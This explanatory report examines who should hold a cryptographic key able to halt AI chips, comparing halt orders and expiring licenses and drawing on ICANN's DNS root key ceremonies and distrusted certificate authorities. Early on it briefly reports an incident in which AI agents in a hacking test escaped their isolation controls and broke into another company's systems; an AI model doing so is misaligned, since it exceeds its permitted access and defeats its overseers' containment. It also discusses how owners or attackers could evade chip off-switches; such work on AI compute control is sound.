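# Custody of an AI chip halt key: lessons from the DNSSEC root key and from distrusted certificate authorities

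## What a halt key is and why its custody matters

A halt key is a private cryptographic key that lets its holder stop AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The key is a long number, and it can stop a chip only because the chip's designer has built in a circuit that checks digital signatures. Such a chip either stops when it receives a signed order to stop (a halt order) or runs only while it keeps receiving signed permits (expiring licenses). In the second case, the key's holder stops the chip by declining to sign new permits.

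So far this is a proposal. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that would not run without valid authorization. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the center thought that versions of the technology already existed but needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip. Petrie (2025) has since designed a circuit for this in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes technical measures that governments could use to prepare for a coordinated halt. Interest in emergency halts of every kind grew after an incident in July 2026. AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test got around the controls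 meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

Suppose data centers in Frankfurt, Singapore and Texas all run AI chips that the same key can stop. Whoever holds the key is subject to some government's laws, may have it stolen, and may change their mind. Who should hold such a key, and what can everyone else do if the holder misuses it, loses it or refuses to use it?

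### The two errors

Custody has to guard against both a halt without cause, in which chips stop although no danger warrants it, and a failure to halt, in which chips keep running despite a real danger.

A halt without cause could come from a thief, a key holder under pressure from its own government, or officials who misread an incident. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that a broader shutdown may do more collateral damage, and a key that covers every chip of a given make is about as broad as a switch can be. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, expects economic harm if someone triggers a switch too aggressively or without clear standards, because so many businesses now rely on AI models for daily work.

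An episode from June 2026 shows how far one government's decision can reach, though it involved no chips. The US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order, justified or not, led it to close the models to everyone worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when, or by what standard, the government may use such power. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* discusses the order from the perspective of Britain, where access ended without warning.

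*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to AI chips, which is the obvious alternative to a signature. Officials might not find the hardware, and their legal authority is uncertain. On-site backup power also kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. A halt key would remove some of these obstacles, because a chip whose license has run out stops wherever it is, even if it has backup power. However, the key would also introduce new ways to fail.

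A lapse in custody can cause a halt without cause or prevent a needed one, depending on how the chip works. If chips obey halt orders, a thief with the key can stop them at will, but nobody can stop them if the key is lost or its holders refuse to sign. With expiring licenses, these effects are reversed. Petrie notes that a thief could issue unlimited licenses and so bypass the off-switch completely, while an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently. A rule that makes signing harder therefore protects against a halt without cause in chips that obey halt orders, but makes one more likely in chips that need licenses.

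### Signatures and the devices that check them

A digital signature uses a pair of matched keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the holder computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that message with the matching private key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. In Petrie's main design, the chip contains only public keys, hardwired into its circuits, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal.

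Custody matters because a valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key. The chip cannot test whether that person had the right to use it or a good reason to.

Careful holders therefore keep an important private key in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than in a file on an ordinary computer. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs with it internally, so its operators can use the key without ever having a copy. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, keeps its most important key in HSMs. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers who attend the signing, describes devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. This is a sound defense against theft, but the holder can also lose the key this way, which is a reason to have backups.

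A relying party is anyone or anything that checks a signature and acts on the result. Web browsers and DNS resolvers (servers that look up internet addresses for other machines) are relying parties, and an AI chip with a halt mechanism would be one too. A public key that arrives with a message proves nothing, because a forger could attach a forged key. A relying party therefore needs a trust anchor, a public key that it accepts without further proof and uses to check other signatures. *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, notes that the decision to trust an anchor takes place outside the system that relies on it. Cryptography cannot make that decision, so a person or company has to.

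On the web, a certificate authority (CA) is an organization that signs certificates, which are small files that bind a website's name to its public key. Browsers use certificates to tell a bank's real site from an imitation. Every browser relies on a root store, a list of the CAs that the browser or operating system accepts. A website's owner picks the CA, but the maker of the browser or operating system decides whether to accept that CA's signatures.

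### Dividing a key

A single keyholder can misuse or lose the key on their own. The usual remedy is a threshold, a rule that any k of n credentials, but no fewer, are enough to use or recover the key. One way to implement this rule is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, and a small example can be worked through with school algebra.

Suppose the secret is the number 5. Its owner picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, say y = 5 + 2x, and gives each of three people one point on it as a share: (1, 7), (2, 9) and (3, 11). Any two people can rebuild the line. From (1, 7) and (3, 11) they get a slope of (11 − 7)/(3 − 1) = 2, so the line crosses the axis at 7 − 2 = 5. One person with only (1, 7) can't find the secret, because lines of every slope pass through that point. The secret could be 4 (with slope 3) or 100 (with slope −93). Real systems use very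 large numbers and a form of remainder arithmetic so that a single share doesn't narrow the possibilities. When three shares are required, they use a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine one.

With a threshold of two out of three, the secret survives the loss of one share and is safe from one dishonest holder, but if two holders refuse to take part, no one can recover it. The blocking group is the smallest group of holders whose refusal prevents a signature. With n holders and a threshold of k, its size is n − k + 1. IANA is the part of ICANN's work that includes running the top of the domain name system. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven credential holders to activate ICANN's signing devices, so five would have to stay away to block a signature. If the rule were five of seven, five holders would have to conspire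 to misuse the key, but only three would have to stay away to block a signature.

Secret sharing has a weakness when the key has to stay in use, because whoever combines the holders' points learns the secret and can keep it. One solution is to leave the key inside an HSM and divide only the credentials that activate the device. Another is to give each holder a separate signing key and require several signatures on the same message. Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties as a defense against key theft, for example through multiple signatures.

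### Credential, authority and control of the accepted keys

In practice, power over a halt key comes in three parts that different people can hold, so whoever has the key may not have all of it.

Holding a credential means having something the signing cannot go ahead without, such as a share, a smart card or the key to a safe. The holder's role can be small. The volunteer who wrote APNIC's account has a physical key to one of the boxes used in ICANN's ceremony and watches the proceedings, but ICANN's staff carry out the signing and the volunteers never handle the cryptographic key.

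Authority to decide is the right to say that chips should stop, and the body that has it is the halt authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would separate this right from the technical means, though for AI models rather than chips. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, but the company would carry out the order. The department would get no direct access to the developers' servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party in the company's position the "intervention owner" and observe that it need not be the developer or owner of the technology. Petrie does not settle who should have the authority to decide, but suggests domestic regulators or the member countries of an international agreement as candidates.

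Control of the accepted keys means deciding which trust anchors a device has. Browser and operating system makers do this through their root stores. For a chip of Petrie's design, whoever decides the circuit layout does it, and only once, because the hardwiring that protects the public keys from tampering also prevents anyone from replacing them after manufacture.

The authority to order a halt, the ability to sign the order, and control over which public key the chips trust can belong to different parties. In a hypothetical example, ten countries sign a treaty and set up a council that may order a halt by majority vote. Each country appoints one credential holder, any six of whom can sign a halt order, and an American company builds the matching public key into its chips. If the council votes for a halt and five of the ten holders refuse to sign, the chips keep running, even though the council's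 decision is valid under the treaty. If six holders sign without a vote, the chips stop, because they check only the signature. If the company puts a different public key into its next generation of chips, the council and the holders can no longer halt those chips, even if no one has stolen a credential.

### Two precedents

No published work seems to fully compare a halt key with the internet's experience of keys that everyone depends on, so most conclusions about it are inferences from the records of DNSSEC and the certificate authority system, which were built for other purposes.

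The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures to it so that resolvers can detect forged answers. ICANN operates the root key, which is at the top of this system, while the American company Verisign operates the zone signing key, which signs the directory's top-level contents. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes this division as unusual, since one organization runs both keys in most zones. ICANN further divides the use of its own key with outside volunteers. Crypto officers hold physical keys to the boxes containing the credentials for the HSMs, and recovery key share holders keep the shares needed to restore the backup. The crypto officers may not have ties to ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure*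 (2025) includes separate plans for unavailable crypto officers, a compromised key and a lost key. These situations are close to the refusal, misuse and loss that a halt key's custodians would have to prepare for. The root key is therefore the better precedent for dividing the use of a key. It is a weaker guide to custody across borders, because both sites where ICANN keeps the key are in the United States, and the volunteer writing for APNIC worries that government action there could keep volunteers out.

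The history of certificate authorities (CAs) shows what dependents can do after a key holder fails. In 2011 browser makers stopped accepting certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, after an intruder used its systems to issue fraudulent ones. In 2017 and 2018 they withdrew trust in stages from Symantec, then among the largest CAs in the world, over repeated lapses in how it issued certificates. This remedy, called distrust, is a relying party's decision to stop accepting an authority's signatures. It requires neither the authority's consent nor the handover of its key. The browser makers could act because they controlled the lists of CAs their browsers trusted, and because a website that lost its certificate could get another from a competing CA. A chip that has run out of licenses can't get more from a competing issuer unless its designer provided for one.

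## Two ways to stop a chip by signature

The two designs differ in what the chip does when it receives nothing. A chip that obeys halt orders can compute without permission until a valid order arrives. A chip on an expiring license stops after a set time or amount of computation unless a new license has arrived.

| Event | Chip that awaits a halt order | Chip on an expiring license |
|---|---|---|
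| The key holders stay silent | Keeps running | Stops when its current license runs out |
| The network fails | Keeps running, even if the holders have signed a halt order | Stops when its current license runs out, even if the holders want it to run |
| The holders lose the key for good | Keeps running, and nobody can halt it by signature again | Stops when its current license runs out, and nobody can license it again |

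The last row assumes that the chip accepts only one public key, which is up to its designer.

An owner who expects a halt order could also deliberately disconnect a data center from the outside world and go on computing. Petrie bases his off-switch on licenses because nobody can reliably deliver an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown location. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, go further and call the refusal to renew a license the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. The owner has good reason to block a halt order, but will make sure a license arrives because the chip won't run without it.

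Licenses are a slow way to halt chips, because nobody can recall a license that a chip has already accepted. A halt takes effect only as existing licenses run out. If licenses last seven days, a chip that renewed an hour before the decision to halt can run for almost another week. Shorter licenses would make a halt take effect sooner but would leave less time to repair a broken connection or replace an absent signer. A halt order could stop a cooperative data center within seconds. A designer could build in both mechanisms, using the order for speed and the license to stop chips whose owners ignore the order, but such a chip would also have two ways to stop without cause.

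Each halt order needs a date or serial number. Otherwise, anyone who recorded an old order could use it to stop the same chips again. The chips also need a way to restart. If restarting requires another signed message, losing the key after a halt leaves them off for good, just as losing a licensing key would.

### An off-switch built into the circuits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Petrie's embedded off-switch as the most detailed published design for a hardware kill switch. Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block does one job the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while authorized. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the chip's area.

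Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and exports them, and the chip's owner passes them on to the authorizer, the party that holds the private key.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against its built-in public key and confirms that the license matches its own nonce.
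5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to a counter, the usage allowance. Every operation it performs subtracts one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's computations fail.

Without the nonce, an owner could save one license and feed it to the chip forever. Petrie calculates the chance that a new 128-bit nonce repeats one from an earlier license, for a fleet of a million chips over five years, at about one in ten trillion trillion. (His stated assumptions give 3.65 trillion licenses, not the 36 trillion he uses, but the chance is negligible either way.)

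The counter measures work instead of time, so a chip running at half speed takes twice as long to use up its allowance, and an idle chip doesn't use it at all. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A data center that loses power therefore needs new licenses before it can resume, even if its chips had days of allowance left. If the network fails at the same time, the chips stay off until someone finds another way to deliver licenses. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days and planning for satellite links, or even for couriers carrying storage devices.

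His example would also require a lot of signing, which he doesn't discuss. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licenses per block per day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. People couldn't meet to approve each one, so unless designers found a way to license many blocks with one signature, machines would have to sign around the clock under standing instructions. The human custodians would decide when to change those instructions or switch the machines off. A halt order, by contrast, might need a signature once in several years, so its key could be kept offline in a safe the rest of the time.

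The scheme can also fail at key provisioning, which means putting the right keys into each chip. Petrie hardwires the public key because writing it into memory after manufacture would allow accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. He also proposes adding some blocks that use secrets shared with the authorizer, in case someone finds a weakness in the public-key method. The factory would write these secrets into the chips and the authorizer would keep copies, so the custodians would have to protect a large store of secrets as well as a signing key. Petrie recommends using a different main signing key for each batch of chips, to limit what a thief gains by stealing one key. He writes that third parties could trust the result only after a detailed investigation of the design, manufacturing and provisioning.

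Such an investigation might include taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. Petrie wants the design to resist a secret billion-dollar project and, more ambitiously, a government that has the chips. Attackers might tamper with the circuits, disturb the chip while it checks a license, or corrupt the design before manufacture. His main defense is to repeat the block across each chip, so that an attacker has to defeat most of the copies without damaging the working circuits beside them, and then do it again on thousands of chips. Even without an attacker, a design flaw in the blocks could stop chips that hold valid licenses, and Petrie relies on the industry's ordinary testing methods to prevent this.

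None of this could happen quickly, because hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, Petrie notes, and new chips take even longer to displace old ones. The leading chip designers would also have to cooperate. Petrie leaves the design of multi-party approval for licenses to later work.

### Rules that can change after the sale

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which Petrie proposed with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, would do more than switch chips on and off. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data to and from the AI chip would pass. The guarantee processor could sign statements about what the AI chip had done, such as that it had trained a model using less than a certain amount of computation, and enforce rules, such as a ban on training runs above that amount. If anyone tampered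 with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and, optionally, destroy the AI chip. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software, and an authorized group could change them by signing an update. To prevent owners from skipping updates, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed one regularly, perhaps every three months. Whoever signs the updates would then in effect hold a halt key. The group could stop every device within three months by signing no updates, or it could sign a rule that forbids all computation, which would stop each device that installed it.

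Petrie and colleagues leave open who should have this power, with possibilities ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. For an international agreement, they suggest requiring certain key states, or a large majority of all participants, to sign each update. No single country could then easily abandon the agreement or use the rules for its own ends. They also describe operating licenses that governments could issue jointly. If a license from any one government in the group is enough, a chip stops only when all of them decline, whereas a single refusal stops it if all must sign.

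In Dalrymple's original concept, the design itself limited what the signers could do. It set permanent limits on future rules, so that no later update could add, say, a duty to report data to the authorities. The four authors now think that early versions probably couldn't implement such limits, and they see little guarantee that the people in charge of the rules would choose to bind themselves. As a partial safeguard, they propose a baseline ruleset that a device would fall back on when its license or its rules expired. Small clusters of chips might still work under the baseline, and so might AI models that the authorities had already approved as safe. However, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later.

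An expired license therefore need not shut a chip down completely. Ansari describes a related proposal from the research organization RAND, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. This softer stop would reduce the harm from a lapse in custody, because hospitals or banks could keep some services going while the custodians solved the problem. But it would also make a needed halt less effective if small amounts of computation turned out to be dangerous.

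Petrie and colleagues also describe a version with no forced updates and no enforcement, in which the device only proves to others how its owner has used it. This version would have no halt key to guard. Even the strictest version couldn't constrain a chipmaking country forever, since the country could start producing chips without the mechanism.

### How close the hardware is

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Ansari rated hardware off-switches as requiring R&D, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement, in which an authority slows or stops a chip after its sale by withholding a license, got the same technical rating but was rated politically speculative.

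Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement "political, not technical". Whoever could disable other countries' chips would hold a single point of geopolitical leverage, which many governments would find unacceptable. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of member states and cannot shut them down remotely. Ansari found proposals to divide the power among several jurisdictions, but none with a detailed design. Ansari also rates as speculative the idea of requiring several parties to sign before a large training run can start, and leaves open what should happen if a signatory doesn't respond.

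The claim about politics seems right about what would remain after the engineering, but the engineering is far from finished. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would leave enough room for protection against well-equipped attackers. Ansari also notes that a guarantee processor puts the whole defense in one place, which is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, coverage would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate covers only the hardware. Governments would also have to agree on custody in that time, before chipmakers fixed the public keys in their designs.

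### Locating a chip is not disabling it

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer argued in a company blog post that building kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers" (Freedom Bunker, *He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026). The argument is strongest against halt orders, since a stolen licensing key could only keep chips running.

Nvidia instead offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects read-only data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service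 that Nvidia runs. On the two newest chip generations, the software also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact.

Attestation uses signatures in the opposite direction from a halt key. The chip's hardware signs a statement, and someone outside checks it. A chip found in the wrong country might get its owner into trouble, but it would keep computing. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that the company will also inspect customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who don't comply.

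Even this limited tool raised suspicions abroad. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that while Nvidia was still developing the location feature as an optional update, China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denied. A feature that could stop chips would presumably meet more resistance, which supports Ansari's point about politics.

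The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the secretary of commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip had been illegally diverted, and it could be software, hardware or something as simple as periodic inspections. Chips in American data centers would be exempt unless exported.

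The bill has come close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. Lawmakers circulated revised language in November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that on December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that backers needed to attach it to the package. She wrote that the bill had changed little and would require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), officials could learn where a chip was but couldn't disable it if they found it had been diverted.

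Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the act, wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips and a license check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This would bring American law much closer to a halt key. How close depends mainly on who would sign the licenses and whether a running chip would have to renew its own, which Foster's brief description leaves open. If chips checked only once, when they connected, an authority could keep new ones from starting but couldn't stop those already running.

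Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking that the Chip Security Act calls for. The industry association Nvidia belongs to had called those requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. Because the account concerns only tracking, it is not evidence that the company could or would build an off-switch.

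The chips already in data centers have neither of the mechanisms that Petrie and his colleagues propose, and security blocks cannot be added to a finished chip, even if a law requires them. Firmware might offer a partial substitute. Ansari notes that the H100 already checks a signature on its firmware when it starts up. Petrie has separately proposed a license check in firmware that would use security hardware chips already have. He considers it the fastest route to an off-switch, but vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks because an attacker could concentrate on a single point of failure. Someone would also have to install the new firmware on each existing chip, probably with the help of the owner whose chip it could stop.

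## How ICANN divides control of the DNS root key

ICANN has run a multi-party signing procedure for the DNS root key since 2010. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and volunteers created the first root key in Culpeper, Virginia, on June 16 of that year. ICANN calls each meeting a ceremony, the usual cryptographic term for a scripted and witnessed use of an important key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* documents one in El Segundo, California, on August 12, 2026.

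### From the root key to a domain name

The names in the DNS form a tree. At the top is the root zone, a file with entries for top-level domains such as .org. The operator of .org keeps a similar file for names such as example.org. Under DNSSEC, each level has its own keys and vouches for a key of the level below, so a resolver that looks up example.org can check the answer from the top down:

1. The resolver already has the public half of the root key, which is its trust anchor. It uses this to check ICANN's signature on the root's key set, a short list of the public keys in use at the root.
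2. The list includes Verisign's zone signing key. The resolver uses that key to check the root zone's entry for .org, which contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of .org's own key signing key.
3. The keys of .org repeat the pattern one level down. One signs .org's key set, and another signs a hash of example.org's key.
4. A key belonging to example.org signs the site's numerical address.

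The root key is used only in the first step. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) allows the key to sign only the root's key set and proofs that ICANN possesses the key, not domain names or addresses.

ICANN seldom needs the root key because it signs only the list of keys, which changes only when someone replaces a key. Verisign's partly automated system signs the contents of the root zone every day with a separate zone signing key, which Verisign replaces once a quarter. If a single key did both jobs, a working system would need access to it every day, and replacing it would mean updating resolvers all over the world. With two keys, Verisign can replace its daily key as soon as the root key has signed the new one.

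At a normal ceremony, ICANN signs a quarter's key sets in advance. It divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs one key set for each. Each signature lasts 21 days, so it overlaps with the next by about 11 days. The ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter starts. Outside emergencies, no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future, which prevents ICANN from signing several years of key sets at once and locking the key away. ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year, but in 2020 and 2021 it held only two each year and signed further ahead.

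Licensed chips would need far more signatures than the root does, about 23,000 a second in Petrie's example. The root's two levels of keys suggest how people could stay in charge of the chips. The custodians could meet once a quarter to sign a short-lived key for the machines that issue licenses, and each chip would check the custodians' signature on that key and the machines' signature on the license. The custodians' own key could then stay in a safe. But whoever ran the machines would control every chip between meetings, much as Verisign signs the root zone's daily changes without any volunteers present. Stopping chips by declining to sign the next machine key would also be slow, because the current key would have to expire first.

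### An ordinary ceremony

Preparations begin a month or two ahead, when Verisign sends ICANN a key signing request. CircleID describes the request as a file of the public keys that ICANN should sign for the next quarter. ICANN's security staff then write a script that sets out each person's steps in order.

The 57th ceremony, held in Culpeper on April 24, 2025, was routine. LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, published *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), an account by one of the four crypto officers who took part. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives the steps of such a ceremony. IANA usually schedules a ceremony from 1 to 4 p.m. and keeps the following day free in case something goes wrong.

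The facility has seven nested tiers of security. The first three lead from the street to the ceremony room, which is the fourth. The fifth is a cage that can be entered only from the ceremony room, the sixth is two safes inside the cage, and the seventh is the contents of the safes. The ceremony administrator, the staff member who runs the proceedings, can reach the ceremony room door alone but can't enter without an internal witness, another staff member who attests that everyone followed the script. Both must be present whenever anyone is inside. The crypto officers have no access of their own and need an escort throughout. Cameras and electronic logs record who comes and goes.

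In the cage, one safe controller opens the equipment safe, which contains the HSMs, and another opens the credentials safe, which contains the crypto officers' deposit boxes. Each controller knows the combination to one safe and may not serve as a controller for the other. Each deposit box requires two keys, the administrator's guard key and one crypto officer's key. The box holds that officer's credential, a smart card in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. The HSM comes out of its safe in a similar bag.

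The group takes the HSM and the cards into the ceremony room. The administrator sets the offline signing computer's clock by hand. Activating the HSM requires three officers' cards, inserted one after another, each with a PIN. The PIN adds no real protection, because IANA sets it to 11223344 on every card under a published policy, so security depends on who can get the cards. At least three officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active.

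Next, the administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive. Each key set in the request is signed with the zone signing key it contains, which proves that whoever wrote the request has the matching private key. A forger could sign with their own key, so someone also has to confirm where the file came from. A Verisign representative whom the participants know, in the room or on speakerphone, reads out the hash of the file Verisign sent. The participants compare it with the hash of the file on the signing computer. A match shows that the file arrived unaltered. IANA also accepts an automatic check, in which the signing system traces the request back to the previous one.

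The HSM signs only after these steps, producing a signed key response, a file with the signed key sets for all nine slots. The administrator copies the file to a portable drive and deactivates the HSM. If deactivation also takes three cards, ICANN prefers to use cards that were not used for activation, which also shows that the spare cards work. Before anyone can leave, the participants seal the HSM and the cards in signed bags and return them to the safes. ICANN then sends the response to Verisign, which checks the signatures against the public trust anchor and publishes the key sets one slot at a time. ICANN treats the signatures for each future slot as confidential until Verisign publishes them.

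Kolkman (2017), a crypto officer, called root signing ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, but they seldom follow the script exactly. Departures from the script are called exceptions, and the crypto officer who wrote for LACNIC had served for two years before seeing a ceremony without one. When an exception occurs, the administrator consults the witness and decides what to do, and IANA treats it as an incident that staff must document.

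### What outsiders can check

Anyone can watch the ceremony's live broadcast and read the draft script beforehand, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*. A few people can attend in person if they apply at least 45 days ahead and pay for their own travel.

After each ceremony, IANA publishes records of it. For the ceremony of February 12, 2025, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* provides 21 files, including eight camera recordings, the script with the notes made that day, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. It also includes the signing computer's operating system and its hash, so outside programmers can inspect the software. There are three signing logs because ICANN was replacing the root key and prepared alternative key sets in case it had to back out of the change.

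An accounting firm also examines ICANN's controls every year, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the reports. The firm must be independent of ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's auditor, and its staff may not have any role in using the root key. However, ICANN pays for the audit, and its management decides, with the auditor's input, how to correct any serious deficiency.

Outsiders can verify what happens at ICANN's key ceremonies better than what happens in the months between them. They can confirm that the published signatures are valid and that the participants followed the script. But if someone secretly used the key on another day, the public wouldn't know until the signature appeared. Between ceremonies, outsiders have to rely on ICANN's seals, entry logs and cameras, and on the auditor who examines the controls. A halt key would have the same weakness. Someone could secretly sign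 a halt order and keep it unused for years, and the public might not learn of it until chips stopped.

### Who has to take part

ICANN counts at least seven people, from four roles, for any access to the HSMs that leads to a signature.

| Role | What the person controls | Needed to sign | Available at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Entry to the rooms, together with a witness, and the guard key to the deposit boxes | 1 | At least 2 |
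| Internal witness | Entry to the rooms, together with the administrator | 1 | At least 2 |
| Controller of the equipment safe | The combination to the safe with the HSMs | 1 | 2 |
| Controller of the credentials safe | The combination to the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 | 2 |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box | 3 | 7 |

In practice, IANA lists nine people for an ordinary signing because it adds a second witness and a system administrator, who handles equipment failures.

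Nobody may hold two of these roles, and nobody involved in access to the root key may also be involved in access to Verisign's key. ICANN requires a background check that covers at least three years and includes previous jobs, references and, where local law allows, financial records. It repeats the check at least every five years.

Misusing the key through the normal procedure would take conspirators from every row of the table, but people from a single row can stop a signing. Blocking a ceremony takes five of a site's seven officers, though the two people who know the combination to one safe could delay it on their own. The delay would probably be short, because IANA has a procedure for forcing a safe open and the other site has its own controllers and seven officers.

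Between ceremonies, a crypto officer's smart card stays in a locked box in ICANN's building, and the officer holds only the key to the box. If the officer loses the key or it is otherwise unavailable, staff may force the box open and change the lock. IANA lists the minimum attendance for this as one administrator, one witness, one safe controller and one crypto officer.

Because the cards are on ICANN's premises and the PIN is public, insiders who could open both safes could also break into three boxes and activate an HSM without the consent of three volunteers. This would violate ICANN's rules and leave behind broken locks, torn bags and camera footage. The officers' keys would therefore do more to expose misuse by such insiders than to prevent it.

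### The backup and its five of seven

There are seven recovery key share holders for both sites together. Each has a smart card with one share of the storage master key, which encrypts the backup copies of the root key. The holder, rather than ICANN, keeps the card in a sealed bag, in a bank's deposit box or somewhere similarly secure near home. IANA asks each holder once a year to prove that they still have their share.

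Ordinary ceremonies don't use these shares, because the working HSMs already contain the master key. ICANN would need the shares if it had to restore the root key to new devices and had no working HSM to copy from. An administrator, a witness and a controller of the equipment safe would retrieve the encrypted backup, and five of the seven share holders would rebuild the master key that decrypts it, so neither group could recover the root key alone.

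ICANN has begun to use newer HSMs from Thales. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) explains that these will hold the next root key. They protect backups with a domain key instead of a storage master key. The threshold is again five of seven, though crypto officers may be the ones who hold the credentials.

A higher threshold makes sense for the backup. Three officers at a ceremony can obtain signatures only from a device in a filmed room, and the key stays inside that device. People who had both the encrypted backup and the master key could in principle extract the root key and use it anywhere, for as long as resolvers accepted it. But the higher threshold also means that losing three shares, rather than five, makes the backup unreadable. If a working HSM survives, ICANN can use it to issue a new set of shares, but all seven holders have to attend.

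### Less than one in a million?

ICANN claims that its rules keep the probability of finding a colluding group below one in a million if 5 percent of trusted persons are dishonest. The practice statement names the binomial distribution but doesn't include the calculation. One possible reconstruction is below.

If each of the seven crypto officers at a site independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that exactly j of them are dishonest is C(7, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(7−j), where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from seven. That gives 0.6983 for no dishonest officers, 0.2573 for one and 0.0406 for two, a total of 0.9962. The chance of three or more is therefore about 0.0038, or 1 in 266, so the officers alone fall far short of one-in-a-million protection.

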